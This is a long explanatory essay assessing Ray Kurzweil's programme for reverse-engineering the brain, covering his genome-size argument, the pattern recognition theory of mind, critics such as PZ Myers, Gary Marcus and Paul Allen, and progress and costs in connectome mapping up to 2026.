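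Watts, Massie and colleagues (2008) reported in *Voice Processor based on the Human Hearing System* that the chip cut noise by 25 decibels, about a 300-fold reduction in power. The company said conventional methods cut noise by 6 to 12 decibels, or 4-fold to 16-fold, according to MIT Technology Review. In listening tests with six kinds of noise, the chip raised the average call-quality rating by 0.77 points on a five-point scale. By 2012, about 50 phone models contained the technology, according to Scientific American's *Mimicking Ear Makes Mobile Calls Clear*.

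The example supports Kurzweil's claim that engineers can turn knowledge of a brain region into useful software, but it is weaker support for his larger programme. Watts himself listed differences between the product and the brain. The brain computes with electrical pulses in slow tissue and never turns its analysis back into sound, while the chip used digital arithmetic on fast silicon and had to produce audio for the person at the other end of the line. The chip's scores show that it cleaned up phone calls, but they are little evidence of how closely it resembled a brain. Kurzweil was also not neutral, since by 2008 the company was naming him among its investors and advisers.

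The model also covered little of the cortex, the region that matters most for intelligence. Kurzweil said in 2006 that it included regions of the auditory cortex, but nearly all the regions on Watts's chart lie below the cortex, in the ear, the brainstem and the midbrain. Watts's 2008 slides assign extensive pattern matching, hypothesis formation, object tracking and associative memory to the cortex. He had expected a realistic model of the whole pathway between 2015 and 2020. Watts (2012), in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, reported that new studies had shown which cortical regions separate mixed sounds and understand speech, but that much remained to be discovered. McDermott (2018), in *Audition*, a handbook chapter on hearing, still found machines worse than people at interpreting sound, particularly speech in a noisy restaurant.

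### Understanding a brain or copying a person

Kurzweil's 2001 essay also described a second use for brain scans, whole brain emulation, which he called more controversial. Researchers extracting a method from a brain region can ignore most of the individual connections because the patterns repeat, but copying a person means including every connection that might hold part of a memory. Kurzweil estimated thousands of trillions of bytes for one brain, which works out to tens of bytes for each of its hundred trillion connections.

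Kurzweil supported the copying route with evidence about single neurons. Researchers at the Institute for Nonlinear Science in San Diego had wired electronic neurons into a network with living ones from spiny lobsters. The mixed network behaved like a fully biological one, with a burst of apparently chaotic activity that settled into a stable pattern. Kurzweil concluded that the researchers' equations for a neuron were reasonably accurate. The experiment is good evidence for that narrow claim, but the equations describe how a neuron responds to signals. An emulation would also need the strength of each connection in a particular brain, which only a scan could provide.

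Kurzweil expected the first programme to be the more common use of brain research and to produce machines not modelled on any particular person. It also avoids the question, discussed in much of the essay, of whether a copy of Kurzweil would be Kurzweil while the original was still alive.

### The other route in the same essay

Kurzweil also described a way to get the software other than reverse-engineering the brain. Engineers could train and evolve large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language and build knowledge from written documents. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the twenty-first century. They could then read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals, gather knowledge from the web, and share what they learned with one another far more easily than people can.

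That passage describes today's language models more closely than anything in the five-step programme does, although Kurzweil stressed networks with highly detailed models of human neurons, and the artificial neurons in current systems are very simple. He gave the idea in that passage one paragraph and called reverse-engineering the "most compelling scenario" because the brain already works. That was a sensible reason in 2001, when no program could learn much from reading.

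### Three hundred million pattern recognisers

In *How to Create a Mind*, published in November 2012, Kurzweil narrowed the target to the neocortex, the folded outer layer that makes up about 80 per cent of the human brain. He called his account the pattern recognition theory of mind. In an interview with O'Keefe (2013), *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, he said that the neocortex consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each, all running the same algorithm. Each module learns to recognise one pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy that grows out of what a person experiences and thinks.

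This was a large change of emphasis. In 2002 Kurzweil had said that the brain has hundreds of regions that work on different principles, and that treating it as a single organ was as wrong as treating the body as one. Both views can be true, because most of Watts's regions lie outside the neocortex. But the new view made the engineering look much easier, because if the parts of the brain that handle language, planning and music all work in the same way, engineers need to learn one method instead of several hundred.

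*Kurzweil's Phantasms*, in First Things, gives an example of how the hierarchy reads a word. One module responds to a vertical line and another to a loop. When both respond, a module above them recognises the letter P. Other modules recognise E, A and R in the same way, and a module at a third level recognises the sequence PEAR. Higher levels would use the same machinery to recognise phrases and eventually abstract ideas.

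Signals also travel down the hierarchy. Suppose the third letter is smudged, so that its strokes could belong to an A or an H. Once the word-level module has P, E and R, it can signal to the letter level that an A is likely, and the letter level can signal to the stroke level which lines are likely.

Kurzweil proposed to build this in software with hierarchical hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of hidden states that can be observed only through imperfect measurements of what they produce. In speech recognition, the hidden states are the sounds that a speaker intends, and the measurements come from the recording. The model stores the probability that one state follows another and the probability that a state produces a given output. The program then searches for the sequence of states that best explains the measurements. In the hierarchical version, a state can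 itself be a smaller model, so the state "P" in the written word PEAR contains a short sequence of strokes.

As an invented example, suppose an H would produce the smudged marks with probability 0.3 and an A with probability 0.2. Also suppose that in the model's vocabulary, the letter after PE is an A 30 per cent of the time and an H only 0.1 per cent of the time. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for A and 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 for H, so the program reads the letter as an A, with odds of 200 to 1.

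In Kurzweil's plan, the hierarchy would start out empty, like a newborn's, and organise itself as it processed examples. Genetic algorithms would tune it by selecting and combining the best-performing settings over many generations. A separate "critical thinking" module would search in the background for ideas that contradict one another. Kurzweil thought that simulating a brain molecule by molecule, as the Swiss Blue Brain Project aimed to do, would be too slow, and that human-level intelligence needed an explicit model of the brain's algorithm.

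Several critics noticed that Kurzweil had been using these methods long before he found them in the brain. He had made his name with software that recognised printed characters, as The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* recounts, and had used hidden Markov models commercially in speech recognition. Prospect's *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* called it a happy coincidence that the neocortex turned out to work like his own voice software. A review quoted in The New Atlantis called the theory a minor variation on ideas behind his old text-reading systems. It is fair to suspect that he read his own methods into the brain. If an engineer picks the algorithm first and then looks for it in the brain, the result is closer to an engineering proposal than to reverse-engineering. It might still work, but not because of brain scans.

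### Marcus's criticism

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued in his review of the book that little in the theory was new except the name. It was similar in spirit to the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and resembled hierarchical temporal memory, which the inventor Jeff Hawkins had been promoting for years. Marcus also thought that such a theory needed a working computer model to support it, and that researchers had already built many similar machines, often with poor results.

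Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) argued against the idea of a single cortical algorithm in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*. After forty years, they wrote, neuroscientists still did not agree on what the supposed common computation was. They suggested that the cortex instead contains many different building blocks. Sensory areas might specialise in recognising patterns, while the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, might hold things in memory, put steps in order and bind variables. Variable binding means attaching any content to a role, as when a person understands both "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", where the animals swap roles.

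The best evidence for a uniform cortex comes from experiments that rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area learned to process what the animals saw. Marcus and colleagues pointed out that the rewired area kept some of its original properties and gave imperfect vision. Nobody seemed to have reported the same result in a region as different as the prefrontal cortex. Marcus and colleagues also listed physical differences between areas. For example, pyramidal cells, the main signalling cells of the cortex, have up to 23 times as many spines (the small bumps that receive signals) in the prefrontal cortex as in the primary visual areas.

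Kurzweil's side can answer some of these objections. A theory can be correct without being original. Differences in anatomy also need not mean different algorithms, since a cell with 23 times as many inputs could do the same calculation on more information. Marcus and colleagues allowed that the cortex might share a common template, which genes and experience then adjust in each area. Whether that counts as one algorithm with different settings or as many algorithms depends partly on how much the settings change, and their evidence does not settle the question.

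The engineering objection has held up less well. In 2014 Marcus and colleagues saw little evidence that uniform architectures could capture language and abstract thinking. Today's language models stack many copies of nearly the same block, each with its own learned settings, and they write, translate and reason well. A repeated, general-purpose learner can therefore do much of what people call thought, whether or not the cortex works that way. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel had mocked Kurzweil's plan as building something that can learn and then giving it things to learn, but that is roughly how AI companies succeeded.

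This vindicates Kurzweil's general idea but not his specific theory. The successful systems do not use hidden Markov models, which he rated well above neural networks in 2012. Success in a machine also does not show that the brain works the same way. A letter to The New York Review of Books about a hostile review of the book had already made the point that computers and brains may both recognise patterns but do it differently.

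### Kurzweil's account after deep learning

Kurzweil joined Google to work on machine learning and language a month after the book came out, and was there when neural networks overtook the methods he had recommended. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he describes deep learning as re-creating the neocortex's flexibility and ability to form abstractions. Many layers of artificial neurons now do the work he had given to a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Researchers had known the basic approach for decades, he writes, but training large networks was impractical until computing became cheap enough. He still considered the AI of the early 2020s weak in areas including memory for context, common sense and social understanding.

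On this account, the brain explains why layered networks work, but building a language model did not require the first three steps of the 2001 programme. Those steps were scanning a cortex, modelling its regions and testing the models against living tissue.

Kurzweil still predicts blood-cell-sized robots, but their main purpose has changed. In 2001 he wanted them chiefly to read the brain's design, though he also expected them to enhance people's thinking. By 2013 he was telling O'Keefe that in the 2030s they would link the neocortex to the cloud, so that a person could borrow a billion extra pattern recognisers for a few seconds during a difficult search. The merger at the centre of the 2024 book depends on this connection. He expects human-level AI to come before the connection, so engineers could build such AI without understanding the brain, but would need to understand the brain to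 join machines to it.

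## Is the brain's design simple enough to work out?

Kurzweil's best argument that the brain's design is simple starts from the size of the human genome. An embryo grows a brain from less than a gigabyte of DNA, so the inborn part of the design cannot contain more information than a large computer program. He was mostly right about that limit. But nobody can tell from the size of a design how long it will take to work out, and his date of 2029 for human-level AI depended on how long it would take.

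### From the genome to a million lines of code

Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, a report for *Wired*, gives the argument as Kurzweil made it in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the subject:

1. The design of the brain is in the genome.
2. The genome has three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits, so the whole comes to six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
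3. The genome is full of repetition. Removing it and compressing the rest leaves about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
5. At 25 bytes a line, that is a million lines of code.

Terry Sejnowski, who headed the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

Kurzweil's figure in step 3 changed from one source to another. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, an early reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. *The Singularity Is Near* gives a range of 30 to 100 million, in a chapter of replies to critics that *Responses to contrarianism in AI* partly reprints. In a 2002 talk he said a genome of only 12 million bytes specified the brain. Even the largest figure is small,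 so the variation does not weaken the conclusion, but it suggests he was estimating loosely.

Kurzweil also described the compression incorrectly. He called it lossless, which means that the original can be restored exactly. But the copies of a repeated sequence have picked up different mutations, and a lossless method has to store every difference. Lossless programs for compressing DNA still leave most of the 800 million bytes. Kurzweil was instead discarding the sequence that he thought had no function. That can be defended, since evolution seems to have preserved less than a tenth of the genome, which would put the part that matters below 80 million bytes.

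The last two steps are rougher still. He gave no calculation for assigning half to the brain, and 25 bytes is a typical length for a line of uncompressed code. Code is repetitive and takes up several times less space when compressed, so 25 million compressed bytes would correspond to several million lines.

The genome is still far too small to list the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of the targets of a hundred trillion connections would fill about 450 trillion bytes. That is some nine million times Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes for the genome.

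In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil argued that the genome specifies processes that start with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves as the person experiences the world. For example, "connect each cell of this type to about a thousand cells of that type nearby" is a short instruction, but a full record of the resulting wiring would be enormous. On this view, most of the detail in a brain comes from chance and experience, and engineers need only the instructions.

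### The quarrel with PZ Myers

PZ Myers, a developmental biologist with a widely read blog, attacked the argument as soon as *Wired* reported it. He called the first step utterly false. The genome, he wrote, contains molecular tools and the rules for when cells use them. The brain then develops through interactions among cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. In his terms, the genome is the data and development is the program, so Kurzweil would have to simulate development to get a brain from the genome.

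Myers gave the example of RHEB, a short protein of 184 amino acids that amounts to only a few bytes in Kurzweil's arithmetic. But RHEB helps to switch on one group of proteins that controls cell growth, and has the opposite effect on a related group. Biologists found this out by altering one protein and measuring what happened to others, and could not have worked it out from the sequence. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to give a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, although DeepMind's AlphaFold program learned to predict the shapes of most proteins at about that time.

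Kurzweil replied that Myers had misunderstood him. He said he had forecast that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one, and had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. In his view, the information in the genome "constrains the amount of information in the brain" before the brain interacts with its environment.

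The *Wired* report supports Kurzweil on the method. It quotes him as saying that the aim was to understand the brain's principle of operation, not necessarily to build a grand simulation, and it reports his view that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. But Kurzweil had said that the design of the brain is in the genome, and he repeated this the following year, so Myers did not invent the claim he attacked.

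Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that he had never cared about the date. He objected that Kurzweil gave no measure of how much people already knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning. He also rejected the argument from information, writing that when a seed of information starts a process and later interactions add more, the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. He compared the brain to an Intel processor. Counting the chip's transistors does not show how much information it takes to write an operating system or a computer game, and building a perfect emulator of the chip does not produce the games.

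Myers also charged Kurzweil with failing to explain how anyone would do the reverse-engineering. That was unfair, because Kurzweil's earlier work had described scanning, modelling and testing one region at a time. But the charge about measurement was fair, and Kurzweil never answered it well.

In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist and blogger Steven Novella tried to judge between Kurzweil and Myers. He thought Myers had been too harsh, and he agreed with Kurzweil that information technologies often accelerate and that computer models of brain regions were making progress. But on the main question he agreed more with Myers, because he thought Kurzweil had misunderstood how brains develop.

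Novella argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, depth perception needs two working eyes, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. This feedback adds information that the genome does not contain. He also objected that the brain's modules are not simply repeated, because each copy connects to other regions and to the body in its own meaningful way. Researchers had got furthest with the primary visual cortex because it is laid out as a neat grid that matches the field of view. Nobody knew how a pattern of connections stores a word, or even how hard it would be to find out.

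### What the genome does and does not limit

Information theory can settle part of this quarrel. The information in an object, in the sense that matters here, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose G is the compressed length of the genome, D is the length of a program that simulates development, and E is the length of a description of the surroundings that development needs. Feeding the genome and the surroundings to the simulator produces a newborn's brain, so:

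information in a newborn brain ≤ G + D + E

Kurzweil counted only G. Myers's point about cells and proteins concerns D, because a genome does nothing without the machinery that reads it. Novella's point concerns E.

But the interactions inside the embryo, however intricate, do not add information in this sense. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi. The digits look random, but they contain no more information than the program and the number of digits to print. Only something from outside the process, such as chance or experience, can add more.

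Chance makes every brain different. Myers was right that no two pyramidal cells are alike and that a cortex of identical cells would not work. But identical twins have nearly the same genome and differently wired brains, and both can think. The differences between their brains therefore cannot be essential to how a brain works, and a program could produce that kind of variation with a random-number generator.

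A similar reply applies to much of Novella's objection. A baby's visual cortex needs visual input to develop, but the baby can grow up in Lagos or Oslo. The language areas need to be exposed to a language, but any language will do. An engineer could supply the right kind of input with cameras and recordings, so E need not be large for a generic brain. E is very large for a particular adult, because it then includes what that adult has learned. Kurzweil accepted this. An engineer who recovered the inborn design would have something like a newborn, and would still have to educate it.

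D is harder to dismiss. In principle it could be short, since the laws of physics and chemistry fit on a few pages and the egg cell adds only a modest amount of information. But a program built that way would have to simulate the chemistry of billions of cells for nine months, which is far beyond any computer. Kurzweil needed a program that was both short and fast enough to be useful. Writing one requires knowing which parts of the chemistry can be left out, and that can't be worked out from the genome's size.

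A short program can also be extremely hard to find. Someone shown a million digits from the middle of pi would have little chance of guessing the few lines of code that produced them. There are about 10^60,000,000 different files of 25 million bytes, so nobody could find the right one by trial and error. Kurzweil instead wanted to examine the finished brain and infer its rules. His plan therefore depends on how quickly neuroscientists can do that, and the argument from the genome doesn't help us estimate it.

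Although the argument isn't evidence that human-level AI will arrive in 2029 or any other particular year, it rules out the view that human-level intelligence must take trillions of lines of hand-written code, because evolution produced it with far less. It also gives a reason to expect general rules under the brain's detail, which makes research more promising than it would be if every circuit had a separate design.

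### The complexity brake

The next year two critics gave a reason to expect the work to slow down. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain research institute, wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* for MIT Technology Review with his colleague Mark Greaves. They argued that a singularity by 2045 would require much better software as well as faster hardware, and that building such software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. They thought neuroscientists were only "scraping the surface" of that.

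AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes three ways researchers could get the software, all of which Allen thought unlikely to succeed by 2045. They could understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. In his view, duplication would still require understanding, because even a good scan would not show how the parts behave. Allen and Greaves pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies, a comparison also reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*.

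They gave two reasons for expecting slow progress. The first was that discoveries come irregularly. Neuroscientists did not discover long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use, or the organisation of the cortex into columns on any schedule. The second was what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* quotes, they wrote that scientists need more and more specialised knowledge as they go deeper into a natural system, and have to expand their theories in ever more complex ways. They said the brain was a clear case. According to The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they held that the closer researchers look, the more variation they find among neurons, so understanding gets harder as knowledge grows.

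The brake can slow research even while tools keep improving. Novella had suggested that in some problems each further one per cent might be ten times harder than the last, though he meant the figures only as symbols. Suppose they are literally true, and the tools of brain research double in power every year, as Kurzweil thought. The tools then become ten times as powerful every 3.3 years, which is just enough to work out one more per cent. At that steady rate, understanding the whole brain would take more than three centuries. If every per cent were equally hard, as in sequencing the genome, researchers who had finished the first per cent would need only about seven more years. Kurzweil and Allen were in effect disagreeing about how fast the difficulty rises, and neither had measured it.

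AI Impacts made much the same criticism of Allen. It found too little in his article to judge whether progress was too slow, and called for comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Novella's example of diminishing returns was speech recognition, whose accuracy had stopped improving much by 2010. A few years later, neural networks made it good enough for everyday use. The effort needed for further progress can rise steeply under one method and then fall when researchers switch to another. Kurzweil made a similar point about paradigms in computing.

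Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine with *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the 2005 book. His main argument, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes at length, was again about the genome. If every structure and circuit in the brain were unique, he wrote, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the genome has only tens of millions, and chemical controls on the genes add little. He concluded that the brain's hundred trillion connections must come from redundancy, citing about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms in the cortex and the repeated circuits of the cerebellum.

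This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every circuit has its own inborn design, but a weaker reply to the complexity brake. Even if most of the variation neuroscientists find is random or learned, they still have to separate it from the underlying rules, which makes their work harder. Kurzweil's figures also rely on the cerebellum, and the blogger who quoted the exchange warned against confusing it with the much less regular cerebrum, which includes the cortex. In 2011 Kurzweil estimated that the cortex has about a billion modules, and a year later he estimated 300 million, so he was not counting something anatomists had already agreed on.

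Allen's claim about software has held up less well than his claim about the brain. The leading AI systems of 2026 came from the approach he listed last and thought was far from succeeding.

### The genomic bottleneck

Neuroscientists later used the arithmetic behind Kurzweil's argument for other purposes. In *A critique of pure learning*, Anthony Zador (2019) observed that artificial networks need enormous numbers of labelled examples, while young animals do not. He argued that this is because most of what animals do is innate, not because they are better learners. They are born with highly structured wiring that also lets them learn very fast. The wiring is far too complex for the genome to specify connection by connection, so evolution has had to compress it into rules. Zador called this the genomic bottleneck.

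Kurzweil had argued from the genome's small size that the brain's design is manageable. Zador agreed that the design is compact but stressed how much it achieves, and he credited evolution with finding it. A foal can stand soon after birth, before it has had time to learn how. Evolution tested its wiring rules over millions of generations, and an engineer who had to rediscover them would be repeating a very long search.

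Researchers have tested Zador's idea on artificial networks. A network's weights, the numbers that give the strength of each connection, represent the brain's wiring. In one version of the method, each artificial neuron has a short label, and a much smaller "genomic" network reads the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight between them. This imitates how growing nerve cells recognise one another by molecules on their surfaces. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes the training as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the large network learns a task, as an animal does during its life. In the outer loop, which represents evolution, the small network changes so that the large one starts each life better prepared.

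The small network cannot store every detail of the large one's wiring. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which surveys this work, the compressed networks still performed well before any training and generalised effectively, because the bottleneck favoured simple patterns over accidental ones. A later version stores a probability distribution for each weight and draws the value from it, which is closer to what Kurzweil said about randomness in the brain's wiring. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) cites growing evidence that such encodings can help artificial systems.

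These experiments support Kurzweil's claim that a short set of rules can specify a large working network. They do not show that the rules would be easy to recover from a brain, because the researchers had the large network's exact weights and could run the outer loop as often as they liked. Neuroscientists have neither advantage. The tasks were also far simpler than what a human newborn's brain has to prepare for.

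### Learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has proposed where in the brain the inborn design lies. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* divides the brain in two. Byrnes's "Learning Subsystem", more than 90 per cent of the brain, includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its parts start life with nothing useful stored in them, like a neural network with random weights or an empty memory. The "Steering Subsystem" is mostly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, older regions deep in the brain. Evolution built its circuits to do specific things. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* gives his view that all human motives, including kindness to others, ultimately rest on these circuits.

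A system that learns from scratch can still have inborn structure. A language model begins with random weights, but its designers have already fixed the number of layers, how they connect and the learning rule. Similarly, the genome could specify a learning procedure for the cortex and leave experience to supply almost all the content.

Byrnes's evidence includes data on newborns and the idea that the cortex uses much the same algorithm throughout. Marcus and colleagues' earlier objections to that idea apply here too. Byrnes was unsure whether neuroscientists in general would accept his view, but Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses it.

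More recent evidence comes from surveys that classify the cells of whole brains. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review of these surveys, reports that the greatest variety of neuron types is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem, even though the cortex and the cerebellum have the most neurons. The review explains this with the same division between learning and steering. A learning region can grow by repeating its modules, while a region full of special-purpose circuits needs many kinds of cell. This fits Byrnes's proposal well, but the number of cell types is only an indirect sign of how much design a region contains, because a few cell types could still form a very complicated module.

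Zador and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to about how much is innate, because Zador was mainly describing what animals do and Byrnes what brain tissue does. A small steering region could produce a great deal of innate behaviour. The two differ more over the cortex, because Zador's emphasis on structured wiring at birth fits poorly with Byrnes's view that the cortex starts almost empty. This matters for Kurzweil's plan. If Byrnes is right, engineers who want the brain's intelligence need the learning procedure far more than the adult wiring, and the many special circuits of the hypothalamus matter mainly to those who also want the brain's motives. If the cortex starts with a great deal of specialised wiring, engineers have many more rules to find.

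## How far have brain mapping and simulation come?

Kurzweil's plan depended on examining the brain itself, and he gave dates for that too. In 2001 he wrote that by the third decade of the century people would be able to map every neuron and synapse in the human brain and re-create them in computers. He expected blood-cell-sized scanning robots by around 2030. In 2002, in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, he called it conservative to expect a detailed model of the human brain within 25 years, by 2027.

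As of December 2026, brain science is far short of these forecasts. The largest complete map of a nervous system covers the 166,000 neurons of a fruit fly, while a human brain has about 86 billion. No computer model reproduces the whole behaviour of any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons. Nobody has built the predicted robots either, and surgeons still have to insert electrodes to record single neurons in a living human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reports that a modern probe picked up about 100 human neurons at a time.

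Kurzweil's main mistake was to greatly overestimate how fast brain scanning would improve. He assumed yearly doubling, which is a thousandfold gain per decade. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the survey, estimates that data collection has grown exponentially, as he expected, but only by roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, doubling about every four years.

### How researchers map a nervous system

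Kurzweil was right that slicing dead brains would come first, and all the maps described here come from dead tissue. Researchers make a connectome in four steps:

1. They preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. More than a thousand such slices would fit into the width of a human hair.
2. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope, which is sharp enough to show individual synapses.
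3. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. One of Google's programs starts from a single pixel and keeps adding neighbouring pixels that belong to the same cell until it has filled in the whole cell.
4. People proofread the result. They look for splits, where the software has cut one neuron into two, and for mergers, where it has joined two neurons into one.

A single merger error, which wrongly joins two neurons, gives one neuron all the connections of the other, so a map with many such errors would be useless for working out circuits. Proofreading is therefore hard to skip, and it has been the most expensive step.

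Current estimates assume a resolution of 10 to 25 nanometres, far finer than the 200 nanometres that Kurzweil thought was nearly enough. Scanning a block of tissue at 10 nanometres produces 8,000 times as much data as scanning it at 200.

### From a worm to a fragment of human cortex

The first complete map of a nervous system was of *C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The researchers bought a computer to trace the neurons, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory. Gerry Rubin, then a graduate student at the same laboratory, recalled in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that they took about two years to realise it was far too weak. They then printed the images and followed each neuron by hand with coloured pens. The project took 15 years, and the published map combined pieces of several worms.

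| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Largest detailed map | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, about 5,000 chemical synapses | 1986 |
| Fruit fly, female | About 140,000 | Whole brain, over 50 million synapses | 2024 |
| Fruit fly, male | About 166,000 | Brain and nerve cord, 125 million connections | 2026 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 523 million synapses | 2025 |
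| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 150 million synapses | 2024 |

Most of the progress in mapping fly brains came from better software. In 2018, people needed about 11 hours to reconstruct one fly neuron. FlyWire, the project that produced the 2024 map of the female fly brain, averaged 19 minutes of proofreading per neuron and took 33 person-years in total.

Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, worked for a decade to produce the male fly map. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) described it in September. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes or antennae to the nerves that drive the legs and wings. Other researchers have released a similar map of a female, so scientists can compare the sexes and individual flies.

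International Business Times reported that the male fly has more than 300 million connections, while Google reported 125 million. The figures probably differ because one sending site on a fly neuron usually faces several receiving neurons, so the total depends on whether one counts the sending or the receiving side.

For mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments. The MICrONS project mapped the mouse fragment, which took more than seven years and over 150 scientists, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. The mouse watched short video clips while a microscope recorded about 75,000 of its neurons, and the team then cut up and mapped the same tissue. Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, told Princeton University (2025) that combining structure and function in one experiment made the data unique. But the fragment is only about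 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain, and by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the output fibres of its 120,000 neurons.

The human fragment, less than a millionth of a brain, came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, but people had fully proofread only 104 of them for the first release, spending more than three and a half hours on each. Its images fill 1.4 petabytes, or 1,400 trillion bytes. That is on the scale of what Kurzweil expected for a scan of the entire brain, but he was counting the information left after processing, and raw images take up far more space.

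The number of neurons in the largest complete map rose about 550-fold in the 40 years after 1986, doubling roughly every four and a half years. A human map needs 19 more doublings, which would take until around 2110 at the same pace. Even if the number doubled every year from now on, as Kurzweil assumed, a human map would arrive around 2045. This is a crude projection from only two maps, the worm's and the fly's, and most of the gain came after software took over most of the tracing. It would also put a whole mouse map in the 2060s, much later than specialists expect.

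### What a whole mouse or human map would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the time and money needed to map all the neurons of a mouse. As Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*, twenty electron microscopes would run in parallel for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, adapted the same estimates and added about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells.

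Schons, one of the survey's main authors, now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million, because of three new methods. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue up to twentyfold with a polymer, so cheaper light microscopes can see the connections. E11 Bio's method makes each neuron produce its own mixture of marker proteins, a barcode that shows whether two fragments belong to the same cell. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons, can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

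This estimate is much less secure than the older one, because nobody has used these methods on a whole mammalian brain. E11 Bio demonstrated its barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is some 45,000 times larger. At PATHFINDER's speed, a whole mouse brain would take nearly seven million hours, so the cost depends heavily on how many of those hours need a person. Still, the fall in proofreading time for flies makes a large saving plausible. Several teams are now trying to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain, which will test the new prices much better.

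Estimates for the human brain are much less certain. The cost of fully mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm, in today's money, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that the cost per neuron will approach $1 by around 2030, and uses a budget of $100 billion for a complete human map.

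That projection is probably too optimistic for the human brain, because human neurons are much bigger and more spread out. A human brain has about 17 times as much tissue per neuron as a zebrafish larva's, and slicing and imaging costs depend on the amount of tissue. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives. New compression methods can shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would still leave about 20 million drives.

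Estimates of the date vary just as much. According to BetaNews, Viren Jain, a Google researcher who works on these maps, said that mapping a whole human brain with the methods of the time might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years. Schons thinks readers of his essay will probably live to see a human brain running on a computer within a few decades. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain wrote that modelling the neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". Kurzweil's map of every human synapse will therefore not exist by 2030.

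### Why wiring is not enough

Even a perfect connectome would not run by itself. It shows which neurons connect, but a simulation needs other facts that electron microscope images show poorly or not at all:

- **The strength of each synapse.** Researchers can count synapses and measure their size, but two synapses that look alike may affect the receiving cell differently.
- **The properties of each cell.** Neurons differ in their ion channels, the tiny gates that control their electrical behaviour, so the same input can make one cell fire and leave another silent.
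- **Chemical signals outside the wiring.** Neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they do not touch. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of such molecules.
- **Learning rules.** A connectome captures one moment, so it does not show how the connections change with experience.

In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on single neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because of chemical signals that travel outside the synapses.

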